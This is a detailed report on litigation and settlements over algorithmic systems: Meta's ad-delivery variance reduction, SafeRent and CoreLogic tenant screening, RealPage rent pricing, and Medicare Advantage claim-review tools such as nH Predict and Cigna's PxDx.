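Meta meets the targets by adjusting bids. While an ad runs, its software periodically measures the variance, then applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the bid for particular users. The part of the software that sets the direction of the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, but not the user's race or gender. In the truck-driver example, raising the bid for Ana from $2 to $5 would lift the ad's score in her auction from 0.03 to 0.06, enough to beat the shoe ad.

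### What the reviewer could not see

Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse to check its calculations, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months, Meta sent the firm a table listing, for each housing ad, the impressions by group and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and its figures matched Meta's exactly.

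A perfect match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the impression counts were right. Guidehouse could do little to check the counts because it had no records of individual users from the live system and ran no test ads. It also received no information about what advertisers paid.

Guidehouse tested parts of the process on simulated data for 10 million users and 10,000 ads. It found that Meta's method of sampling users was consistent with random selection, and that the results depended somewhat on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race. Raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 60% changed coverage by about two percentage points, less than the margin by which Meta beat its targets for race.

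The Justice Department last updated its case page in January 2025. The latest report listed there, from December 2024, covers May to August 2024, so the page doesn't show how Meta performed during roughly the last 22 months of oversight.

### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads, one with the Variance Reduction System and one without. They couldn't use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare those, which switches the system on. Instead, they used six other ads, including ones for a hair product, golf and two universities, and declared one copy in each pair as a housing ad. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget, with an audience drawn from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender. Testing the six ads for two traits on three separate audiences made 36 pairs.

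The system reduced the skew. Without it, all 18 ads had a variance by race above 10%. With it, all 18 fell below 10%, and 15 fell below 5%. There was less room for improvement on gender, since 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without the system.

These figures rely on estimates of Meta's eligible ratios, which outsiders can't see. Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that ran with the system. This is partly circular, because ads will tend to be close to their own average. They also checked how many people on each list Meta had matched to real accounts. The matched people were 43% Black and 45% male, compared with estimates of 42% and 45%, which suggests that the estimates were about right.

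On average, the system also cut the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost per thousand people reached by 12.02%.

For the hair product, which the researchers expected Meta to show disproportionately to Black women, they also compared the number of people reached in each group. In four of six comparisons, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. Researchers call this leveling down, and it can happen in the truck-driver example. Meta could bid $5 for Ana or cut its bid for Dan to $1. The lower bid would reduce the ad's score in Dan's auction to 0.04, and the shoe ad would win. Both changes make the audience more balanced, but only the higher bid for Ana shows the job ad to someone new.

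Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without any binding targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair ad under each label on three audiences, and compared the share of impressions that went to Black users:

| How the researchers labeled the ad | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| Housing (binding targets) | 43–44% |
| Job or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% |
| No label (system off) | 60–65% |

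The baseline was about 42%, so the voluntary version removed only a small part of the skew. The comparison covers one ad and three audiences, but it is unusually direct evidence that a binding target matters, because the company and the basic system were the same and the main known difference was what Meta was required to achieve.

### Gaps in the 2022 terms

Imana and colleagues found three weaknesses in the settlement. The most basic is that it counts impressions, although seeing an ad at all matters more to a renter than seeing it repeatedly. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the impressions are evenly split and the variance can be zero. Counting the people reached in each group would fix this.

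Another weakness is that every ad above the minimum size counts the same toward the targets, so Meta could in principle meet them without correcting who sees the largest ads. The 81% target for race, for example, lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using 2024 political ads, whose sizes Meta publishes. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of 1.3 billion impressions. They didn't find that Meta had excluded large ads, and their $20 tests couldn't have shown it. They suggested separate targets for small and large ads.

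The third problem is that the terms don't prevent leveling down. A rule that the system must not reduce an ad's total impressions would help.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the system covers only race and gender, although the government's complaint also included disability and national origin. The system also doesn't check combinations, so an ad could be balanced by race and by gender while reaching very few Black women.

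Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined result with one $20 campaign that used Meta's system. Across 36 comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in every group in the vast majority of cases, at a lower cost per person. The extra cost therefore seems to come from how Meta built its system, and making an audience fairer doesn't have to reduce its size.

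Advertisers couldn't easily do this themselves, because they often don't know the makeup of their audience and the 2019 rules stop them from choosing people by gender. Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes. But dividing money explicitly by race might raise its own legal objections, which could be one reason Meta chose a less direct method.

### What Meta kept

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Meta's developer instructions, *Special Ad Categories*, still listed the restrictions in May 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded that Meta's rule requiring advertisers to declare housing, job and credit ads was still in force on July 9, twelve days after oversight was due to end.

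| Change | Where it came from | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers must declare housing, job and credit ads | Private settlement | In force on July 9 |
| No choosing people by age, gender or ZIP code; 15-mile minimum | Private settlement | In force in May |
| No Lookalike or Special Ad Audiences | Justice Department for housing ads; Meta also applies the ban to job and credit ads | In force in May |
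| Variance Reduction System | Justice Department for housing ads; Meta extended it to job and credit ads | Unclear |
| Similar limits on ads in Canada and Europe | Meta's own decision | In force in May |

On this evidence, the restrictions from the private settlement have lasted. The settlement's three-year term probably ran out in December 2022, and the 2022 order then made Meta keep the settlement's main rules for housing ads until June 2026. Meta also kept the rules for job and credit ads, although no such order required it to. It extended the limits to Canada in 2020, to Europe in 2021 and to a wider range of US financial products in 2025. By then the restricted menus were a standard part of buying an ad, and removing them would have risked a new lawsuit for little extra revenue.

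Meta credits the legal action for the categories, which companies rarely do. It states in its instructions that it created them to support commitments in "a historic settlement agreement". It describes the Variance Reduction System more as its own initiative. In a January 2023 statement that TipRanks quotes, Meta vice president Roy Austin said that the system built on the company's "longstanding efforts" against discrimination, but also that Meta had worked on it with the Justice Department for more than a year.

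The private suits were one of several sources of pressure on Facebook in 2019. ProPublica had published its findings before any of the private plaintiffs sued, the housing department was pursuing its own case, and Washington state had a settlement with the company, according to Claims Journal. But the private suits deserve most of the credit for the menus, because the NFHA agreement contains the detailed rules that Meta still uses. The change to the auction came mostly from the government's case, since the private plaintiffs had won only a promise to study the issue. The government may have done better partly because by 2022 it could draw on three years of outside tests that the 2019 plaintiffs didn't have.

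It is harder to say whether the auction is still fairer. The Variance Reduction System works inside Meta's software, and Meta's instructions to advertisers don't mention it. Meta seems to have loosened a related restriction. Jon Loomer's *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting*, a post on an advertising blog, reports that Meta now lets these ads use its automated audience tools, and asks how such tools could discriminate when the advertiser isn't picking anyone. One answer is that a tool can discriminate without using gender, as Special Ad Audiences did in the 2019 tests.

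Outsiders could settle the question about the Variance Reduction System by repeating the paired-ad test. The original 36 pairs cost at most $1,440, at $20 an ad.

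## Tenant screening and rent-setting software, 2018 to 2026

Some landlords use other companies' software to screen applicants and set rents, and renters have sued over both kinds. One screening company agreed to stop scoring some applicants, and landlords and others accused of using shared software to push up rents agreed to pay about $360 million.

### How a score becomes a refusal

Mary Louis applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021. She had a housing voucher, so a public housing authority would pay part of her rent directly to the landlord. The screening company SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her, The Guardian reported. When she asked the management company to reconsider, it replied that it didn't accept appeals and couldn't override the result, according to the Associated Press.

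The SafeRent Score runs from 200 to 800. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the formula relies heavily on credit history and eviction data. Credit history includes debts unrelated to rent, such as credit-card balances. Landlords can't adjust the formula, but each one chooses the lowest score it will accept. SafeRent's software compares the applicant's score with that minimum and tells the landlord to approve, approve with conditions, or decline.

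If an applicant scores 540, a landlord with a minimum of 500 gets a report recommending approval, and one with a minimum of 600 gets a report recommending refusal. SafeRent can then say that the landlord set the cut-off, and the landlord can say that SafeRent produced the score.

SafeRent's formula did not account for housing vouchers. Housing authorities pay more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent on average, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a case page from Cohen Milstein, the law firm that represented Louis. At 73%, the authority would pay $1,460 of a $2,000 rent and the tenant would pay $540. If the tenant stopped paying, the landlord would lose about a quarter of the rent, but the score treated the tenant as if they owed all of it.

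A landlord still has some reason to check a voucher holder's record, because tenants can damage an apartment and even $540 can be hard to pay on a low income. But these are reasons for a different test, and they don't explain why a formula built on ordinary debts should predict damage or missed payments.

### Louis v. SafeRent

Louis and another renter, Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent and a property manager in May 2022, bringing a disparate impact claim under the federal Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law. They alleged that the score led landlords to refuse voucher holders disproportionately and hurt Black and Hispanic voucher holders most.

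SafeRent argued that these laws didn't reach tenant-screening companies. The credit bureaus' trade association supported it, and the Justice Department and the federal housing department supported the renters. On July 26, 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the housing claims go ahead against both defendants but dismissed a consumer-protection claim. She found it enough, at that stage, for the renters to allege that landlords relied solely on the score and that the score had unequal effects. She didn't decide whether the score discriminated.

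SafeRent had fought the case for more than a year, but it agreed in principle to change its product less than four months after the ruling. According to Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024), both sides were preparing for discovery when they chose to negotiate. SafeRent gave the renters' lawyers documents about how its scoring models worked, on condition that only the lawyers could read them. The parties agreed on the product changes at a one-day mediation on November 6 and on the money by December 22.

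The timing suggests that the ruling strongly influenced SafeRent's decision to settle. SafeRent said that its scores comply with the law but that litigation is "time-consuming and expensive" (Fortune 2024). Both explanations can be true, because the ruling left SafeRent facing the expensive part of the case. Because the case settled early, the public learned very little about the formula, and the next plaintiff will have to start again.

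The court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including $1.1 million for the renters' lawyers. The other $1.175 million had to cover $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas and the cost of running the settlement, which the parties expected to be $110,000 to $135,000. That left a little over $1 million for people in Massachusetts whom landlords had refused because of their scores. In the settlement agreement's example, 800 people file valid claims and share $1 million. The 400 who belong to one of the two classes get $1,000 each, and the 400 who belong to both get $1,500 each. These payments are larger than the $50 to $150 that Allstate's customers could claim over its credit formula, though still small for someone who was refused an apartment.

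### What SafeRent can still send to landlords

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) sets five years of rules, which vary with which of SafeRent's three scoring models ("affordable", "market" or "no-credit") the landlord uses.

| Application | What SafeRent can send |
|---|---|
| "Affordable" model, any applicant | Background information, but no SafeRent Score and no accept/decline advice |
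| "Market" or "no-credit" model, landlord certifies that the applicant has no voucher | Score and advice, as before |
| "Market" or "no-credit" model, no certification | Background information, but no SafeRent Score and no accept/decline advice |

SafeRent can bring back a score for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organization both sides accept, finds it valid for them. If another company supplies the score, that company must have it validated by an organization both sides accept. SafeRent must also train landlords on the differences between the models.

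The remedy against SafeRent is stronger than what most of the earlier private suits obtained. SafeRent had to remove the score and can't introduce a revised one without an outside check. Allstate replaced one formula with another that it could later drop, and Facebook kept a version of its Lookalike tool that built nearly the same audiences.

The settlement paid only Massachusetts renters, but its rules on scores have no state limit. They refer to SafeRent's customers in general and to any "publicly-funded federal or state housing voucher", so on a plain reading they apply nationwide. The renters' lawyers have described the benefit more narrowly, as protection for voucher holders in Massachusetts. If SafeRent read the terms that narrowly, a voucher holder in Ohio might still get a score. A nationwide rule would make this one of the few private settlements to help many more people than it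 paid.

The new rules help applicants without vouchers only if their landlord uses the "affordable" model. Otherwise, SafeRent can still score them with a formula that counts ordinary debts. This includes Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers, whom the lawsuit didn't cover.

Voucher holders can also still face a cut-off based on credit. The agreement lets SafeRent pass on a credit score from another company, such as FICO, as long as the report names the source. Cohen Milstein cites Urban Institute figures for October 2021 in which the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. A landlord who replaced a SafeRent minimum with a credit score of 650 would therefore exclude more than half of Black consumers and fewer than half of white ones. The landlord could also reject people after reading the background information, because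 the settlement removed a recommendation and left the decision with the landlord.

It is also unclear whether SafeRent has complied. The agreement requires no outside monitor, audit or regular reports. The five years begin when SafeRent itself certifies to the renters' lawyers that it has made the changes, which it had to do by late March 2025. SafeRent doesn't have to check whether an applicant has a voucher, so a landlord can get a score by ticking the wrong box, by mistake or on purpose. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) lets the court enforce the agreement for the same five years, but someone would first have to notice a violation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse had recorded no further developments in the case as of May 2025.

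The lawyers could easily check whether reports still include a score or advice to decline, as Louis's did, by collecting recent ones from voucher holders in several states. To learn whether the change helped, they would also need information from landlords on how many voucher holders got apartments before and after it.

### The same company at trial

SafeRent was called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions when it faced an earlier suit. Carmen Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued it in April 2018 over CrimSAFE, a product that searches for applicants' criminal records. On July 20, 2023, six days before Judge Kelley's ruling in Massachusetts, a federal judge in Connecticut decided after a trial that the Fair Housing Act didn't cover the company.

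Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident in 2015 left him with a brain injury. Her building's manager, WinnResidential, ran his name through CrimSAFE in April 2016 and refused him. The report to on-site staff showed only that CrimSAFE had found a record. In December, Arroyo learned that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge had been withdrawn by April 2017. She filed a complaint with Connecticut's civil rights commission, which held a hearing on June 13, 2017. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in ten days later.

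Unlike the SafeRent Score, CrimSAFE lets the landlord choose which types of offense count, how serious they must be, and how old they can be. It can look back up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges, and it reports any record that fits the landlord's settings. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit relied heavily on these settings in its February 2026 ruling on the appeal, *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*.

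The Second Circuit, which covers Connecticut, New York and Vermont, disagreed with the trial judge on one point. It held that the Fair Housing Act doesn't exempt any type of defendant, so a screening company can be liable in principle. But a plaintiff must show that the company's conduct directly caused the refusal, and foreseeing the refusal isn't enough. The court concluded that CoreLogic hadn't caused the refusal, because the landlord had chosen the settings, decided which employees could see the details, and made the final decision.

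The conclusion is reasonable on these facts. WinnResidential chose to count charges that hadn't led to a conviction, and it changed the default setting to hide the details from its on-site staff. CoreLogic instructed the landlord in its report to verify that the record applied, but WinnResidential had told the state commission that it didn't know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. Each company relied on the other to consider the applicant, and neither did so properly for more than a year.

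Louis might have done better than Arroyo under the same test. SafeRent wrote the scoring formula, landlords couldn't change it, and the report recommended a decision. But landlords chose the minimum score, so a vendor would argue that the landlord, not the vendor, refused the applicant. The ruling doesn't bind courts in Massachusetts, and SafeRent had settled more than a year earlier. A screening company that faced the same claim in New York today would have less reason to settle.

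The ruling also gives vendors an incentive to add settings for the landlord to choose and a message telling the landlord to verify the result. These changes can reduce a vendor's legal risk even if they don't change who gets an apartment. In Mikhail's case, the leasing agent didn't follow the message and told Arroyo that WinnResidential had refused him. Edelman described a similar problem with grievance procedures in employment law.

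The Second Circuit also threw out the fair housing center's claim. The center had argued that it could sue because it had spent money responding to CrimSAFE. The court relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision about abortion pills and said that an organization can't create an injury by choosing to spend money against a practice it opposes. The center had tried to withdraw its claim five months after the oral argument, but the court refused and ruled on the issue. The ruling on who can sue could matter more than the rest of the decision. Fair-housing groups brought the suit that changed Facebook's ad menus in New York, which is in the Second Circuit, and Facebook would now have a much better chance of getting such a suit dismissed. A group could still sue if the practice directly interfered with a service it provides, such as housing counseling.

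The trial judge found one violation, in how CoreLogic handled Arroyo's request for her son Mikhail's file, and awarded $1,000 in statutory damages plus punitive damages. The Second Circuit reversed that ruling because the court certificate Arroyo sent as proof of her authority had no visible seal. After almost eight years, CoreLogic owed the plaintiffs nothing, and no order required it to change CrimSAFE, its tenant-screening software. Mikhail had got his apartment in 2017 through the complaint to the state commission.

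The federal government supported the renters in both cases. In the Connecticut appeal, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* urged the court to overturn the judgment, but by the time the court ruled, the government had turned away from disparate impact claims.

### Did other screening companies follow?

The SafeRent settlement binds only SafeRent, so a competitor that still scores voucher holders can offer landlords a service that SafeRent can't. The law firm Cohen Milstein says the settlement sets a baseline that screening companies nationwide should follow, but the firm has reason to present its own settlement this way.

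Around the same time, TransUnion's rental-screening subsidiary did change its practices, but to address errors in its records. It agreed to a class settlement in 2022 over inaccurate criminal and eviction records, and federal regulators obtained an order against it in October 2023 that also dealt with record errors. These changes wouldn't have helped Louis, because a score based on accurate records can still turn away voucher holders who would have paid their rent.

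The competitors' legal position also varies by region. Judge Kelley's ruling in Massachusetts gave them a reason to worry about lawsuits over scores, but it came from one trial judge, and SafeRent settled before any appeal. The Second Circuit's decision binds trial judges in three states. A cautious screening company would probably respond to both by giving landlords more settings, but only the Massachusetts ruling gives it a reason to examine what its score measures.

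### How RealPage recommended rents

RealPage sells software that recommends a rent for each apartment. Landlords used to supply it with private data, including the rents that tenants actually paid and how many apartments were empty. The software combined this with data from other landlords, some of them competitors in the same area, and suggested prices that could change daily. Landlords could accept or reject the suggestions. ProPublica described the system in October 2022, and renters began suing within days.

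Private data is valuable because advertised rents don't show discounts, such as a free month. In an invented example, a landlord has 100 apartments at $2,000 a month, with 92 occupied, and all the leases renew at once:

| What the landlord does | What competitors do | Apartments occupied | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rent at $2,000 | Nothing | 92 | $184,000 |
| Cuts rent to $1,900 | Nothing | 98 | $186,200 |
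| Cuts rent to $1,900 | Cut their rents too | 93 | $176,700 |

A quiet rent cut earns the landlord an extra $2,200 a month if competitors don't notice it, but costs $7,300 a month if they match it. Competitors are more likely to notice when they use software with access to actual rents, so the landlord has less reason to make the cut, and renters lose the discount even if landlords never speak to each other.

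The renters alleged that landlords' use of RealPage's software amounted to a conspiracy to fix prices, which antitrust law forbids. RealPage said that landlords set their own rents and that its software led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using pricing software raised rents faster than others when demand was strong and cut them faster when it was weak. They also found that rents were higher where more landlords used the software, and estimated the increase at about $25 a month per apartment.

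### Money from the renters' suit, terms from the government's

Courts combined the renters' suits in Nashville, where a judge let the main claims go ahead in December 2023. The Justice Department and eight states brought their own case in August 2024, almost two years after the first private suits.

The private case ended in the larger payment. In July 2026 the law firms Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026) announced settlements totaling $359,925,000. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the class covers people who rented directly from a landlord at a property licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case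 wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court had approved the agreement by early November.

Governments collected much less from landlords. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that one large landlord paid $7 million. The District of Columbia, which had sued separately, got $1.4 million from two landlords, who also agreed to change their pricing practices (Brown 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*). It got another $9.3 million from two more (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

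But the government negotiated the detailed changes to the software. In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement with no payment and no admission of wrongdoing. Its main terms concern the data:

- RealPage can't use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent.
- It can train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- Its models can't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
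- It must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or brought competitors' prices into line.
- It must stop surveying landlords to collect sensitive information about competitors.
- It must accept a monitor appointed by the court.

RealPage can still use a landlord's own data and rents that anyone can see in public listings.

In both the rent-setting litigation and the Ingenix case over doctors' fees, private plaintiffs sued first, and their suits probably made the government's case easier to bring. But ProPublica's article on rent-setting software came before the private and government suits over it, and may be the main reason for both.

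### Whether the new terms change much

RealPage's lawyer presented the settlement with the Justice Department as confirming that changes the company had already made or planned were legal, which supports the view that the terms altered little. Under the terms, many landlords in a city can still take recommendations from the same program, and if they all give it the same public listings, it may still recommend similar rents. A model can also learn from year-old data how renters in general react to a price increase, and those reactions don't change quickly.

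The ban on current private data probably matters. In the example above, the landlord's cut is profitable only if competitors don't see it, and old data can't reveal this month's discount. The rule against features that limited rent cuts also affects the recommendation directly. If RealPage made some of these changes before November 2025, the lawsuits could still have influenced them, because defendants in several cases faced large claims at the time. The settlement turned the changes into commitments that a monitor can check, which SafeRent's settlement lacks.

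The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing software cost renters in affected apartments an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Its monthly figure is almost three times Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the assumptions. The Council also belonged to the administration that was suing RealPage. If the Council was right, the renters' $360 million is less than a tenth of the cost for 2023 alone. Even at $25 a month, a household would have paid $300 extra in a year.

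Both estimates measure the effect of using the software, not what happened after RealPage changed its data. Comparing rents before and after November 2025 would be misleading, because rents also depend on local wages and how many new apartments open. The best comparison would be between buildings that used RealPage and similar buildings nearby that didn't, but Calder-Wang and Kim's results suggest that even this could understate the benefit. If the software also raised rents at the nearby buildings, removing its advantage would lower rents at both.

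### City and state bans, and the suits over Yardi

Some legislatures have gone further than the Justice Department. San Francisco banned certain rent-setting software in 2024, and cities including Philadelphia and Minneapolis followed. In October 2025 New York became the first state to pass a ban. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech because it covers even recommendations based on public data. If RealPage's reading is right, the law bars landlords from doing something the federal settlement allows.

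It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed to these laws. They kept RealPage's practices in the news for three years, but ProPublica's reporting could have persuaded some city councils without the lawsuits. Unlike the settlement, the bans apply to every company that sells the same kind of software.

Renters have also sued over Yardi, RealPage's main competitor. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle let a case against Yardi and several landlords go ahead, and said that the alleged agreement would be illegal without any need to weigh its benefits against its harms. The judge in the RealPage case had required that weighing, which makes it much harder for plaintiffs to win. In a separate California case, a state judge ruled for Yardi in 2025 because the evidence showed that its software didn't use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents.

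The California ruling may influence software more than a settlement would, because it shows vendors that they can win by leaving out the data that reveals secret discounts. Leaving out that data changes what the software calculates, which the messages and settings that protected CoreLogic did not.

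## Software that reviews insurance claims, 2022 to 2026

Colossus and Ingenix helped insurers decide how much to pay. Since 2023, patients have sued over programs that they allege decide whether an insurer pays at all. The suits against UnitedHealth and Humana had not reached a ruling on class certification by autumn 2026, so the main question is whether the software changed while the suits were pending.

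### How nH Predict reaches a patient

Medicare Advantage lets older people get their Medicare benefits through a private insurer. Many members go from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility. The insurer has to cover the stay only while the patient meets Medicare's criteria, such as needing daily skilled care that is practical only in a facility.

UnitedHealth's insurance arm began using a contractor, naviHealth, to manage these stays in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need, and where they are likely to go afterwards.

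UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of what happens next. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow the patients. They can approve care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether Medicare's criteria cover a stay, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors who serve as medical directors. UnitedHealth says only these doctors refuse coverage, and they don't rely on nH Predict.

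The plaintiffs in the Humana case say the estimate effectively determines the decision. In their part of the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), they say naviHealth makes its nurses and doctors follow the estimate precisely.

Even on UnitedHealth's account, the tool can affect who loses coverage, whether or not the doctors see its estimate. Coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, though UnitedHealth says the coordinators make the final choice of date. In a hypothetical example, a patient needs 28 days of care, coordinators repeat the review every seven days, and each review has a 20% chance of wrongly ending coverage. If the tool's estimate leads to a first review on day 23, the patient faces one review and has an 80% chance of keeping coverage throughout. If a lower estimate leads to a first review on day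 13, the patient faces three reviews and has a 51% chance.

### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken of Wisconsin broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth admits that he was receiving physical therapy that July, that his plan stopped covering his care, and that someone appealed for him, but it denies wrongdoing. After Lokken died, his estate sued in November 2023. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported that the proposed class could include thousands of people in 21 states.

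In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the Medicare Act overrides state law on the same subject. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty to act in good faith. The plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so he could consider whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered.

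This makes the case much narrower than its publicity suggests. UnitedHealth could win or lose however accurate nH Predict's estimates are, because the claim depends on whether doctors really made the decisions. The company might reduce the risk of future suits by rewriting its plan documents, much as an Illinois employer can keep its fingerprint clock and add a consent form. Medicare's rules would still apply, but patients would no longer have the claim that got this suit into court.

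The parties have fought mostly over discovery. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors, and then ask for judgment before the rest of discovery. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025). In March 2026 she ruled on the plaintiffs' requests for documents, in the same court's *Order* (2026):

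| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how it works, what it was for, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle this kind of care, and on the expected savings | Company-wide value, revenue and profits |
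| Staff | Pay, evaluation and discipline records of those who recommend coverage decisions | Discipline records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on the tool, and records of government investigations into AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

Some of the records must go back to 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealth used the tool. Elkins thought that changes in training, incentives and denials after July 2019 could be circumstantial evidence for the plaintiffs. The records let the plaintiffs' lawyers make a before-and-after comparison that outsiders usually can't, but the public may never see most of them.

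The plaintiffs won't get the model itself, so they can't rerun the system and test alternatives. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* counts that ability as a strength of suits over algorithms. Elkins's reasoning follows from the contract claims, since the accuracy of the estimates doesn't settle who made the decision. The documents she ordered are still valuable, because plaintiffs in Stewart's survey almost never succeeded without access to evidence.

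UnitedHealth has been slow to produce documents. By February 2026 it had produced about 5,500. It then missed the March 30 deadline for the records Elkins had ordered, blaming the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records almost nine years old. She gave it another month, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*.

The plaintiffs seek damages mainly on the theory that everyone in the class overpaid for a plan that didn't deliver the promised review. This theory helps them ask for a class because they wouldn't have to prove that each patient needed more care. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. Medicare reviews the insurers' bids, which include the calculations behind the premiums.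 The plaintiffs objected in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth had known about the overpayment theory since 2023. Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defense on September 1, according to the minutes of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). If the defense succeeds, the plaintiffs may have to rely on each patient's own losses, which are much harder to prove for a group.

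The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) set a December 31 deadline for the plaintiffs to request class certification and a trial-ready date in December 2027. In September, Elkins told the parties to propose later dates, so a trial would come at least four years after the suit began and more than five years after Lokken's injury. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to September 18, 2026, includes no certification request or ruling.

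### Barrows v. Humana

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, also hired naviHealth, which its rival UnitedHealth owns. Patients sued Humana in December 2023. In August 2025, a federal judge in Kentucky dismissed the claims under state statutes but let four others proceed, for breach of contract, bad faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. The judge reasoned that these four were mostly about whether the contract allowed AI in the review process (Mealey's, 2025, *Humana Must Face Some Claims In AI Benefits Processing Case*). These plaintiffs have more claims left than those suing UnitedHealth, and they could win a larger award if they prove fraud.

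Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" and says that doctors made every refusal individually, using only Medicare's criteria. It also argues that the proposed nationwide class probably includes millions of members, and that nobody used nH Predict for at least one of the named plaintiffs. This last point could be a serious problem for the class, because patients can hardly blame a tool that played no part in their cases, and working out who was affected may mean opening millions of files. The plaintiffs could reply that naviHealth's records should show which patients had an estimate, which would at least narrow the group.

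Discovery is further along in the Humana case. Humana had delivered documents fourteen times by July 1, 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026). The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed naviHealth, and three of its former employees had begun handing over documents to Humana. These witnesses could matter more than any policy document, because both insurers' written policies leave coverage decisions to doctors.

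The *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky set an October 15 deadline for the plaintiffs to request class certification. Humana's response is due in January 2027 and the plaintiffs' reply in April, so a ruling is unlikely before then. In September 2025, both sides told the court they saw no prospect of a prompt settlement.

### Cigna's batches

Cigna's program, PxDx, checks the procedure on a bill and the diagnosis against a list of pairs that Cigna accepts, and doesn't predict anything about the patient. If the pair isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor for refusal.

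ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors could sign off on these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting program that doesn't use AI and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests. It also said that nobody goes without care, because the reviews take place after treatment. This is true but incomplete, since the patient may still get the bill.

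Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 over its PxDx process for reviewing claims. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had abused its discretion by treating PxDx as enough to meet that requirement.

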